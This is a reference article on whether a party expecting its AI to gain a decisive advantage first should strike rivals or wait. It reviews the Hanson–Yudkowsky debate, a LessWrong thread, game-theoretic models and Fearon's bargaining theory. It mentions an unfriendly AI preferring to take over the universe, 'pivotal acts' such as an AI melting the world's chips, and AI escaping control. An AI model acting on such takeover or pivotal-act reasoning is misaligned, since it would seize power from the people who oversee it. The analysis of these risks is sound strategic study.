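# Whether to attack a rival or wait when you expect your own AI to become decisive first

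## What is the question, and where was it first asked?

Several states or companies may be building advanced AI at the same time, and the first to succeed could gain lasting control over all the others. Each therefore has a reason to consider attacking its rivals' projects while it still can. But a party that expects its own AI to come first also has a reason to wait, because if its forecast is right, a war now would endanger something it is about to win anyway. Rivals who make the same forecast may conclude that they should attack before that happens. An earlier decision is whether to start such a project at all, given that other countries may respond by bombing it.

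Political scientists and economists have long studied similar problems, mostly in the context of nuclear weapons. The AI version took its present form in two informal online arguments, in November 2008 and October 2009. Only a handful of comments in the second are relevant here.

### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term for what the winner would have, a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term covers both good and bad arrangements, so a world dictatorship that no rebel or foreign power could overturn would qualify, as would an equally secure democratic world republic. Bostrom thought a good singleton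 could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot, but that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. He also warned that creating a singleton by force is costly and risky where opponents have significant power, and noted in parentheses that trying to prevent one can be too.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If a system matched its own engineers in March and was far better than every research team by September, its takeoff would have lasted six months. "Foom" is older slang for a takeoff that lasts only days or hours.

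A *decisive advantage*, short for Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", is a lead large enough to let its holder disarm or overrule every rival. A country that could disable all foreign nuclear missiles in one night, and stop anyone from building more, would have one. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, distinguishes domination from the ability to destroy, because a dominant power may also need to be safe from existing and future attacks. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the opposition. A technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might give its holder no advantage today.

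Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave the standard explanation of why AI might confer such a lead when better tanks or drones do not. A state that lags slightly in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if AI takes over the work of research, the first state to have it speeds up everything else it develops, and a rival only months behind may be many technological generations behind. For illustration, if AI made research twenty times faster, a six-month lead would be worth ten years of ordinary progress. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap of many generations was much more likely to let the leading power safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals, though they did not think any one generation of weapons would be decisive over the one before. Gaps of months or years are also quite normal. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960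 and 1964, and spying greatly helped the Soviet Union test as early as 1949.

In a *preventive attack*, a state strikes now because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. For example, it might bomb a rival's data centres because it thinks the rival's AI will overpower it in three years. In a *preemptive attack*, a state strikes first because it believes the other side is about to strike. It might hit the rival's airfields after watching crews load the bombers. A preemptive attacker thinks war is coming anyway, whereas a preventive attacker chooses a war that might never have happened. Most of the attacks discussed here would be preventive, at least to begin with.

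The *leader* is the party whose AI is likely to take off first, and the *trailing side* is the rival whose AI is likely to take off later. *Waiting* means continuing one's own project without attacking the other side's. It therefore differs from pausing, and a rival may find it as alarming as a mobilization.

### An earlier warning

The general worry is older than the blog debates. Bostrom's note cites a conference paper by M. Gubrud, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, about a future in which self-replicating machines or advanced AI fully automate the production of weapons. Gubrud argued that rough equals would then feel pressed to start building up first, because each lost generation of replicating machines would leave the slower side outnumbered by a further factor of two. A technically inferior state might begin in secret and, once its enemies caught on, feel compelled to use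 its advantage before losing it. An established superpower might see a newcomer building up fast and attack. (Gubrud called that attack preemptive. By the definitions above it is preventive.)

Gubrud also considered a state that wins the race outright. It would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that prevents the rise of a competitor or face that competitor later on roughly equal terms. But Gubrud doubted that any state would get so far ahead. Nuclear weapons would remain a deterrent for a long time, and politicians might not have the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal. So the paper deals mostly with near-equals and hardly discusses a party that confidently expects to be first and has to decide what to do in the meantime.

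### Hanson and Yudkowsky, November 2008

That party became central in a debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who hoped to see someone build a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals are reliably good for people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts and many of the comments they exchanged. They mainly debated whether an AI could improve itself very fast, but war also came up.

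The question arose from a scenario that Yudkowsky posted on 27 November. In it, several states are racing to run copies of human minds on computers. Extremely fast computers already exist, and one state gets copies of researchers working a day before the rest. The copies think ten thousand times faster than people. In an hour they do about a year of work and raise their speed to a hundred thousand times human. In the next hour they do about ten years of work and reach a million. The leading state could publish its methods and let everyone catch up, but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick that would give another tenfold gain. Yudkowsky said he did not believe the details of the story. He wanted to show that races become less stable as each competitor depends less on outside suppliers and research, because a small lead then helps produce a larger one.

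Hanson (2008) replied two days later in *Total Tech Wars*. People can frame any conflict as a total war, Hanson argued, if they think that the other side wants total victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that one side's gain is the other's loss. They then stop cooperating and put everything into winning, which gives their opponents good reason to do the same. Hence, Hanson wrote, "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Likewise, anyone with enough reason to think that powerful others saw a technology as a war might be forced to treat it as one. Hanson therefore urged people to stop talking loosely about AI in these terms, and not to treat other people's loose talk as strong evidence of what they would do. Hanson added that governments have a poor record of guessing which technology races they can win, and that they overrate both the benefits of being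 first and the harm of being second.

The post makes two passing remarks that bear directly on whether to attack or wait. The first is that a total war need not involve any shooting for most of its length. The best strategy may be to grow quietly, or to let others wear the enemy down, and convert one's resources into military power only at the end, for a final blow. A leader who waits could be doing this, and a rival would find it hard to tell restraint from preparation. The second remark is that added variance hurts whoever is ahead in a contest and helps whoever is behind, so the strong have reason to fear a big technological transition, while the weak have reason to hope for one.

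Yudkowsky first objected to the phrase "total tech war", which he thought might itself spark violence. He had been planning to write "winner-take-all", which implies no fighting. He then distinguished three cases. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody comes to dominate, whether or not the competitors share their results. It might be steeper, so that one competitor pulls ahead if they hoard their results but none does if they share. Or there might be cliffs, where one more discovery gives somebody the option of taking over, however much they all shared before. He argued that the prophecy can fulfil itself only in the second case. He placed nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third.

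This is a good reply on who can dominate, but it is much less helpful on who will attack. A government that believes it is facing a cliff has a reason to bomb the leading project, even if progress would in fact have been smooth. Expectations can therefore cause a war in all three of Yudkowsky's worlds, though they decide who dominates in only one. Hanson instead replied that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or starves you, and that anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs a very good argument for it.

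Yudkowsky also assigned payoffs to the winner's options. An unfriendly AI that has just gained a decisive first-mover advantage can share its technology and trade, for a payoff of 10, or take over the universe, for a payoff of 1,000. He expected it to choose the second. His comparison applies only after the AI has the advantage, when nobody can hit back. It doesn't cover the months or years before that, when the leader is still vulnerable and the others still have weapons that work, which is when the choice between attacking and waiting arises.

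On 30 November Yudkowsky tried to separate the facts from the accusation. He wrote that a winner-take-all technology is one where some local party tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. He said that properties of the technology create that option, "which is not a moral stance", and that someone who has the option may never use it to hurt anybody. He asked what Hanson would do if the world turned out to be like that. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky objected that someone who came to believe in large local jumps in capability should be asking how to avoid a total war.

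Hanson's next comment has been remembered longest. He wrote that telling the world you are building an AI and plan for it to take over "sounds to me like a declaration of total war". He held this view while granting that you might reasonably seek as large a coalition as possible, and might plan for the AI not to favour its makers. He also granted that you might "reasonably see your hand as forced", because other projects would take over the world if yours did not. He even said he might well join the coalition himself on Yudkowsky's assumptions.

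Yudkowsky replied that he didn't fit Hanson's description of total war, since he tolerated dissent, liked luxury and cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket. The Friendly AI project, he added, had "yet to stab a single person in the throat". Hanson declined to argue over the term and asked him to picture a man who steps on an ant without trying very hard. If the ant understood, it might well call that total war, and the man could suffer badly if he had announced his intention and greatly underestimated what the ant could do. Hanson concluded that if a new AI cannot easily take over the world, projects that say they plan a takeover could start a serious and harmful conflict for nothing.

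I think both men were right about what each cared about most. As Yudkowsky said, writing a program is not an act of violence. But a rival deciding whether to attack will consider what the program might soon do to it, and the builder's clear conscience is poor evidence about that.

Their remaining disagreement was about speed. In a second post on 30 November, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's view, including its conclusion that if nobody can prevent every other attempt at AI, the only reasonable strategy is to try to be first with a friendly one. Hanson did not dispute that conclusion. He could not accept the premise that an AI would go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, a time far shorter than one team's usual lead over another and shorter than others need to react. Neither of them went on to ask whether the leading team should attack the others first or leave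 them alone.

### The LessWrong thread, October 2009

Someone did ask the following autumn, on the discussion site LessWrong. In a short post, *Are you a Democrat singletonian, or a Republican singletonian?*, PhilGoetz (2009) wondered whether Americans would vote to build a singleton if they could, and whether their ideas about its design would divide along party lines. Readers voted the post down to minus 14, and most of the 37 comments concern American politics.

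A commenter called wedrifid answered the second question by saying that opinion would divide between the United States and the rest of the world, which would drop nuclear weapons on it. The comment was rude and partly a joke (it exempted Australia, which would ask to come along), but wedrifid insisted that other countries with the power to stop an American singleton project would not tolerate one. Even without them, wedrifid argued, at least one of the American military services would probably try to seize control before the system was ready. Great power makes other people "desperate to stop you while they can", which is the motive for preventive attack.

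Another commenter, DanArmak, generalized the point, arguing that any powerful group would try to stop any other from building a singleton because allowing this would be a "total, extreme, irrevocable surrender of independence". A third participant, Vladimir Nesov, disagreed in part, saying that a singleton built by someone else is still better than a risk to humanity's existence if it is friendly to people in general. DanArmak accepted this but asked how an outsider could know that it would be friendly, since the builders might make a fatal mistake or make something friendly only to themselves.

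To press the point, DanArmak described a foreign government or a start-up that is building a singleton and says it is for the good of all mankind. It lets nobody inspect the work, for fear of competition, and it turns down offers of help. An onlooker can do one of the following:

1. Destroy the project by force ("use your biggest bombs, no questions asked").
2. Conquer the builders, try to recover their technology, and use it to build a singleton of one's own.
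3. Conquer them, but publish everything and open the work to anyone who wants to take part.
4. Ignore them.
5. Defend them against attackers.
6. Ignore them but start a rival project and try to finish first, whether in secret, publicly but behind closed doors, or in the open with others invited.

DanArmak added the last option in an edit, commenting that anyone who chose to race would need a very good reason not to conquer instead, since the winner takes all. DanArmak predicted that most people, governments and armies would choose to destroy or conquer.

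Wedrifid agreed, but said the only credible alternative to destroying or conquering the project would be to ignore it when "the agent predicts their own singleton to foom first". This one sentence in a comment is the earliest clear statement in these exchanges that a party expecting to win might leave its rival alone. Wedrifid gave no argument for it. DanArmak did not address it in reply, and repeated that with so much at stake, no group would find another open and reliable enough.

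### What the sentence claims

The sentence is a remark about behaviour, though read as advice it tells the leader to wait. DanArmak had been forecasting what governments would do, and wedrifid replied that one kind of party might "credibly" do something else. Whether waiting is also the rational choice for that party needs a separate argument, which has to weigh the danger of letting a rival continue against the danger of starting a war. The condition also depends on what the agent predicts, which may be wrong, and two rivals can each predict that they will be first. A party that expects its own system to foom must already have a project, so "ignoring" the rival can hardly mean sitting still. The leader leaves the other project alone and carries on with its own, which combines the fourth and sixth items on the list.

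The word "only" also implies something about the trailing side. If ignoring the rival makes sense only for a party that expects to be first, then the trailing side should attack. Wedrifid reached this conclusion by elimination, but too hastily. Nesov had just given a reason for an onlooker to hold back, which was that the builder's singleton might be tolerable and the alternatives worse. Wedrifid partly conceded this elsewhere in the thread, admitting to knowing of some people not worth killing even if they were getting close. No one considered that the leader might offer the trailing side something in return for peace. Even if the claim is only sometimes true, it matters to the leader, because a leader who waits is betting that the trailing side will not attack in the meantime.

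The remaining claim concerns whether to build at all, and the two commenters drew different conclusions from the same threat. Wedrifid doubted that a public American project could ever get far, because of the bombs. DanArmak inferred that anyone who tried would do so in secret, so the threat gives them a reason to build alone. DanArmak also noted that a project open enough to satisfy most people would escape the dilemma, because it would be so open that no separate groups would remain to fight over it.

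## Why would a party that expects to be first wait instead of attacking?

Wedrifid gave no argument for leaving a rival alone when one expects to "foom first", but people who study great-power politics have a familiar one. According to a 2018 essay in The American Interest, a country whose position is steadily improving has little reason to risk everything on an early showdown, because it could lie low until it has overtaken everyone and other countries defer to it without a fight. A leader in AI is in much the same position, because waiting favors it and a war might spoil prospects that are already good. Whether it should wait then depends on how good those prospects are, how much a strike would improve them, and how much harm the war would do.

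### A simple model

The following model is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the works cited. Suppose two parties are racing, and the leader cares only about who finishes first and how much harm a war would do. Finishing first is worth 1 to the leader, and finishing second is worth 0. If the leader waits, it has a chance q of finishing first, so waiting is worth q.

The chance of losing is then 1 − q. A strike on the rival's project removes some share of that risk, called e. A strike that ended the rival's project for good would have an e of 1, and one that only halved the danger would have an e of 0.5. After the strike, the leader's chance of being first is q + e(1 − q). But the war has a cost, C, which is a fraction of what is at stake, meaning the difference in value between being first and being second. Attacking is therefore worth

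q + e(1 − q) − C.

Waiting is worth q, so attack pays only if

e(1 − q) > C.

The risk that the strike removes must be greater than the cost of the war. For any strike that does some good, this means q must be below 1 − C/e.

If the losses from war would equal a fifth of what is at stake (C = 0.2), a leader that is 90% sure of finishing first should wait. Even a perfect strike, which makes victory certain, would be worth only 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while waiting is worth 0.9. A leader that is only 70% sure should attack, because waiting is worth 0.7 and the same strike is still worth 0.8. The break-even point is an 80% chance of finishing first. If the strike removes only half the risk of losing, the break-even point drops to 60%, so the leader with a 70% chance should wait as well.

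| Cost of war (C) | Share of the risk removed (e) | Attack pays only if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | it never pays |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The fourth row shows an alarming case: when the losses from war are only a hundredth of what is at stake, a leader with a 95% chance of winning gains by attacking, even if its strike works half as well as it hoped. So wedrifid's condition, expecting to be first, is enough reason for a party with a solid lead to wait when the losses from war are large relative to the stakes. When those losses are much smaller than the stakes, the leader has to be nearly certain of winning for waiting to be the better choice.

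### What counts as a costly war?

Because C is a ratio, it depends on how the leader values second place as well as on how bad the war would be. Suppose that finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth nothing, and a war does 20 worth of damage. Then C is 0.2. If the rival would run the world tolerably well, so that second place is worth 60, only 40 is at stake, and C rises to 0.5 for the same war. A perfect strike is then worthwhile only if q is below 0.5, and a strike that removes half the risk is never worthwhile. This example illustrates Nesov's remark about a tolerable foreign singleton.

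Some analysts also doubt that whoever comes first gains everything and whoever comes second gains nothing. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that superintelligence has no discrete threshold. The United States would not automatically become supreme by getting there a week before China, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also a think tank, adds that a state that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* goes further, arguing that AGI would probably be less revolutionary in war than people suppose, and that preventive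 conflict over it should be unlikely if policymakers agree.

Others put the stakes far higher. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, the others might fare against it as the Aztecs did against the Conquistadors. They think some leaders may consider sabotage or attacks on data centres if the alternative is a future in which national survival is always at risk. For anyone who sees second place that way, C shrinks towards zero. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a RAND paper on whether the AI race makes war more likely, gave the answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

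An attack could start an enormous war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, expect a preventive war with a peer or near-peer to be extremely damaging for the United States even if it had a good chance of winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that either might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage.

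The decision depends on the cost that leaders expect, and they often expect too little. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Kim and Morrow (1992) built a formal model of a rising and a declining state and found that wars over shifts in power become more likely as the expected cost of war falls. They also argued that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. But big wars have begun as small ones that other powers then joined. The First World War started with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. A leader who counts only the cost of the opening raid on some data centres is therefore likely to estimate C much too low.

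### The president who is behind

The economist James Miller imagined such an attack in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012), and later quoted the passage in a LessWrong discussion, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. In the fourth of several scenarios, China will probably finish its AI a few months before the United States, so the American president orders the immediate bombing of the Chinese development sites, which American spies could find because the project is so large. When the generals worry about retaliation, the president answers that the American team works in submarines that the Chinese military cannot detect. He plans to tell the Chinese this as soon as the attack begins, and to promise to treat them extremely well after the takeoff if they do not strike back.

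This president is behind, and almost everything in the story favours an attack. His chance of being first if he waits, q, is low, say 0.1. His spies know where the target is, so a strike might remove nine-tenths of the risk that the Chinese finish first. That would raise his chance of winning by 0.81, which would justify even a very destructive war. Suppose instead that the Americans are on track to finish a few months ahead, so that q is 0.9. The same strike would add only 0.09. If the war would do as much harm as a 0.2 drop in his chance of winning, the president should wait.

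The submarines and the promise have a separate role, which is to make the war less harmful to the attacker. Retaliation could not save the Chinese project or destroy the American one, and the promise gives the Chinese something to lose by taking revenge. (Whether they would believe it belongs with the trailing side's reasons for attacking.) These devices would work for a leader as well, so being ahead protects a rival from attack only as long as the leader cannot find a way to attack without suffering much harm. If the devices brought C down to 0.05, a president with a 90% chance of winning would gain by bombing too.

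### Stopping the rival later

The inequality compares a war now with no war at all. But a leader may expect to have to stop the rival's project eventually, since a second powerful AI could threaten whatever the first one achieves. In that case, the leader should compare stopping the project now with stopping it after the leader's own AI takes off.

Miller wrote that the first nation to create an obedient "ultra-AI" would instantly be able to terminate its rivals' AI projects. He was explaining why nations would race, but the same claim gives the leader a reason not to attack. A decisive advantage might let it stop its rivals later without killing anybody. Suppose that finishing first is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, that a war now would subtract 0.2, and that shutting the rival down later would subtract 0.02. A leader with a 90% chance of finishing first can then expect about 0.88 from waiting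 and at most 0.8 from attacking now.

A ruthless leader can follow this reasoning as easily as a kind one. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States might reassure its rivals, warn that an aggressive state could gain so much from a decisive advantage that it would be willing to wait until it had one. So, as in Hanson's account of total war, the trailing side learns little about the leader's intentions from not having been attacked yet.

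How much the leader gains by waiting depends on whether finishing first really gives it a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think this is far from clear, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues also cite other writers who expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

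A state might build the first AGI and find that its rival is still well armed and catching up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) argue that preventive war is unlikely overall, but they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If they are right, some states that wait will only postpone war, though they may then fight with better weapons. They will avoid the losses of a war only if their lead becomes decisive before the rival catches up.

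### Keeping the option to strike

Waiting also lets the leader change its mind later, whereas an attack cannot be undone. If the leader can monitor its rival's progress, it can wait as long as it stays ahead and attack only if the rival surges.

Suppose that q is 0.7, which leaves a risk of 0.3, and that a strike would remove 80% of that risk but start a war that lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2. The strike reduces the risk by 0.24, which is more than the loss from war, so attacking satisfies the basic inequality. Attacking now has a value of 0.74, compared with 0.7 for waiting passively.

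But suppose the leader watches the rival. In 70% of cases the rival never catches up, and there is no war. In the other 30% it surges, and the leader notices in time only half of the time. The leader then attacks, which turns certain defeat into an 80% chance of victory, less 0.2 for the losses from war, for a net gain of 0.6. Since this happens in 15% of cases, watching adds 0.09 and raises the value of waiting from 0.7 to 0.79. This beats attacking at once, even though the leader misses half of the surges. With these numbers, it needs to catch only about two in nine. Watching does better because it leads to war in only 15% of cases, while attacking at once always does.

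Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a fuller version of this for nuclear weapons. One state can invest in a bomb programme, and a second state has imperfect information about its efforts and progress. Unless the two reach a deal, the second state watches and attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. It sometimes realizes too late to stop the programme, or starts a war over progress the first state never made. The second state wants to stop its rival from getting a weapon but isn't necessarily racing to build its own. An AI leader has even more reason to wait, because it may win the race in the meantime.

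The option is valuable only if the leader can see the danger and still do something about it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current ways of assessing its capabilities are imprecise. A late strike may also be much less effective than an early one, because the rival may have moved its chips underground by then. In the example above, if a late strike could remove only 20% of the risk, the leader would lose as much as it gained by striking late, so the option would be worthless and the leader would have to choose between attacking now and never attacking.

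This difficulty is extreme in another of Miller's scenarios, where China's programme consists of only twenty software engineers and the CIA has little hope of infiltrating it. The president considers proposing that each country monitor the other's project, but concludes that both would display a fake project and continue the real one in secret. Because he cannot watch the Chinese project, he cannot keep the option of striking it later. He cannot bomb it now either, because he doesn't know where it is, so e is close to zero. He orders his generals to proceed quickly with their own project, so the secrecy makes the race more frantic without making a strike more attractive.

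Some American analysts want to prepare the option in advance. The CNAS report recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, and an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building it. The report considers preventive strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough puts China close to reaching AGI first. An entry on the OECD's AI incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), records that critics widely called the suggestion reckless. The suggestion fits the pattern above, in which the state that expects to win does not attack, but reconsiders if it falls behind. CNAS also concedes that AGI may emerge in a way that is neither discrete nor observable, which would make it hard for a state that waits until the last moment to know when to strike.

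### When a successful strike makes things worse

A strike may not improve the leader's chances, although the worked numbers so far were all calculated on the assumption that it does. A rival with missiles or good hackers can hit back at the leader's data centres and power stations. The war may also cut off supplies that both sides need. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and that a war between the United States and China could easily stop those shipments to everyone.

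In the model, this can make e negative. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of finishing first, and its strike destroys the rival's project completely. Retaliation then damages the leader's project so badly that its chance of being first falls to 70%, because a third country may now overtake it. The leader's risk of losing has risen from 10% to 30%, so e is −2. The leader would have been better off waiting even if the war had done no other harm.

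The danger of retaliation is greatest for the parties that are most likely to win. A project with a 10% chance of success has little to lose. One with a 95% chance can gain at most five percentage points from a perfect strike, but could lose all 95 if its rival retaliates. Miller's president could ignore this danger because his team was safe in its submarines. Projects that need huge data centres and a constant supply of chips and electricity are much easier to hit.

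Even a strike that only delays the rival could be useful, though. Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, observes that the benefits of a strike may be too temporary to justify the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. That is a serious problem for a state that wants to keep its neighbour from ever having a bomb, but a leader in AI needs the delay to last only until its own takeoff, so three years might be plenty. If the leader is only a few months from finishing, however, the rival probably wasn't going to catch up anyway, and the delay would help little.

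An attacker may also face trouble from third parties. In *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, Silverstone (2016) argues that a preventive war can succeed on the battlefield and still leave the attacker less secure. His main evidence is the conduct of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor. In 1875, France was rapidly recovering from its defeat by Germany a few years earlier. General Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, calculated that a planned reorganization would add 144,000 men to the French army. He thought France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and that waiting for it would mean 100,000 more German deaths than fighting soon. Bismarck agreed that the danger was growing and that Germany would win if it fought at once, but he refused to attack because he expected such a victory to unite Russia, Austria and England against Germany. He refused again in 1887, when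 Moltke and his deputy asked for a winter attack on Russia.

Nobody can know whether such a coalition would have formed, but talk of war alone led the British prime minister, Disraeli, to look into an alliance with Russia in 1875. Bismarck also had a reason to attack that an AI leader lacks, since he expected his country's relative position to get worse. But Germany had to live with its neighbours for decades, whereas a leader weeks away from a decisive advantage might gain it before any coalition could act. A leader two years away would risk facing a coalition, as Bismarck did, and the new enemies it made by attacking could refuse to sell it chips.

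### Does anyone with a safe, fast AI need a war?

Several people in an online discussion argued over whether an AI builder who is confident in its system would ever have reason to use extreme violence. They were discussing "pivotal acts", drastic steps by one actor that permanently stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. The usual example is an AI that melts all the world's advanced chips.

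One participant said that the builder has to know beforehand only that its AI is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intended, and not whether takeoff will be fast or even whether the AI will succeed in its task. The evidence for alignment would be a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had survived experiments. If takeoff is fast, the AI deals with the rivals, so no one has to bomb them first. The participant saw nothing very destructive in this plan unless the AI turned out to be misaligned.

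A critic worried about a different kind of plan, which very slightly improves humanity's chances if takeoff is fast and a single winner emerges, but does massive damage if the world still has many powers. The critic guessed that a full nuclear exchange would probably kill fewer than a billion people, but still did not want anyone to start one because they were convinced it would prevent superhuman AI. The critic called it "a terrible policy" to let everyone who believes the world is about to end take any step that kills fewer than a billion people. Someone else replied that a person capable of triggering a nuclear war could probably find another solution. The critic asked whether that solution would also keep everyone from having enough chips to build a superintelligence. If not, the policy would still permit the war and would still be bad.

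These arguments leave a confident leader with very little reason for war. If it is right about its system, q is close to 1, and at 0.99 even a perfect strike adds only 0.01. If takeoff is slower than it expects, finishing first is probably worth less than it thought, so the harm from war is larger relative to the gain. A party that has a safe design but is a year behind a rival might still want a war to gain time, but it is no longer the leader and is in the same position as Miller's president. A leader might also have reason to attack if it fears the rival's AI could escape control and kill everyone. That case, Miller's fifth scenario, needs a different calculation because coming second is then not the worst result.

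### Why not remove even a small risk?

A leader might find a 2% chance of losing the whole future intolerable and decide to strike to reduce it, however costly the war. The inequality seems to support this, because C approaches zero as the stakes grow, so any strike with a positive e becomes worthwhile.

But a war can also lose the leader the race. Suppose the leader's chance of winning if it waits, q, is 0.98, and a strike would remove half of the remaining risk, raising that chance to 99% if the leader's own project survives the war. If the war has a 2% chance of wrecking that project, the leader's overall chance falls to about 97%, which is worse than waiting. A strike improves the leader's chance only if the risk of wrecking its project is below about 1%. A more valuable prize doesn't change this, because both options are chances of winning the same prize. It seems unlikely that any government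 could be 99% sure its most important data centres would survive a war it started with a nuclear power.

Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. Levy, who quotes him, adds that inaction is also a gamble, since no one knows how far a state's position will decline or what its adversary will do. Neither attacking nor waiting can make the leading party safe, and it may also judge the odds poorly. Levy cites evidence that people take more risks when they are facing a loss, and that political leaders take excessive risks to maintain their current positions. A government that already thinks of the future as its own could easily see a rival's 2% chance as a threatened loss.

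War is also rarely the only way to reduce the risk. Levy lists covert action, arms, allies and economic renewal among the alternatives open to a state that fears decline. The party leading in AI could spend the money a war would take on guarding its secrets, buying more chips or finishing sooner. Any of these might raise q by a percentage point or two without giving anyone a reason to attack.

The argument for attacking to remove a small risk is much stronger when the attack is also small. Suppose a leader is 98% sure of winning, and hidden sabotage would remove a tenth of the remaining 2% risk, or 0.002, while losing the leader only 0.001 of what is at stake. By the inequality, the leader should go ahead. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, but this leader needs only a short delay. The danger is that the rival finds out who did it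 and treats the sabotage as the start of a war, leaving the leader with a loss much larger than 0.001.

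## Why might the trailing side attack, and what could the leader offer it?

The trailing side, unlike the leader, has reason to hurry, because each month brings it closer to living under its rival's AI. Still, a war would hurt both sides, and the leader expects to gain so much that it could offer generous concessions for peace. But most of those concessions would have to be promises, and after takeoff nobody could make the leader keep them.

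### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, imagines a country called Strongland that has an 80% chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville, in a war. If Weakville gave Strongland 80% of what they would fight over, both countries would be better off than if they fought, because neither would suffer the losses of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments still go to war.

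One is that governments have secrets about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about them. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and a good plan, but they could not explain the plan to the Russians without spoiling it. Likewise, a trailing side that had found a way to disable the leader's data centres could prove it only by showing the leader what to repair. Delaney adds that satellites can give a fair idea of how much computing power a country has, but not of which algorithms it runs or how capable its AI is.

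Fearon's other answer is the *commitment problem*, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. A state that is growing stronger may promise to be moderate later, but once it is strong, it will have the power and a motive to demand more. The other state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning. In 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid war, but Fearon thought such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger.

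### A worked bargain

Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values a benefit one period later at 0.9 of the same benefit now. The whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. The leader's AI will take off at the end of the first period. The trailing side can expect to win half of the stream, worth 5, if it fights before then, but it will win nothing if it fights afterwards.

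Suppose war costs the trailing side 0.2 a period, or 2 altogether, so that fighting is worth 3. To keep the peace, the leader can hand over all of the first period's prize, which is worth 1. It can also promise a share of every later prize, but the trailing side will not believe the promise because the leader will be able to take everything by then. The trailing side attacks, since 3 is more than 1. If war cost it 0.45 a period, fighting would be worth only 0.5, and the trailing side would accept the 1 and keep the peace. The two options are worth the same when war costs 0.4 a period.

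A believable promise would also prevent the first of these wars. A share of 0.3 in every period is worth 3, the same as fighting, so the trailing side would prefer anything slightly better. The leader would gladly offer this. If war reduces its payoff by 0.2 a period too, it can expect only 3 from fighting, compared with nearly 7 from the deal. Both sides would be better off than at war if the trailing side received any share between 0.3 and 0.7. They fight because the leader cannot commit to giving it such a share in every period.

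### The general formulas

In Fearon's own model, the declining state may still have some chance of winning a war later. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from the next period on, δ the discount factor (0.9 above), and c the declining state's total cost of war. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the other state accepts it or fights. Once the rising state is stronger, it demands as much as it can without provoking a war, which is p₂ + c(1 − δ) of each period's prize. The most it can offer beforehand is the whole first period. The declining state therefore compares

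(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

from fighting now with

1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ))/(1 − δ)

from accepting. With a little algebra, it attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

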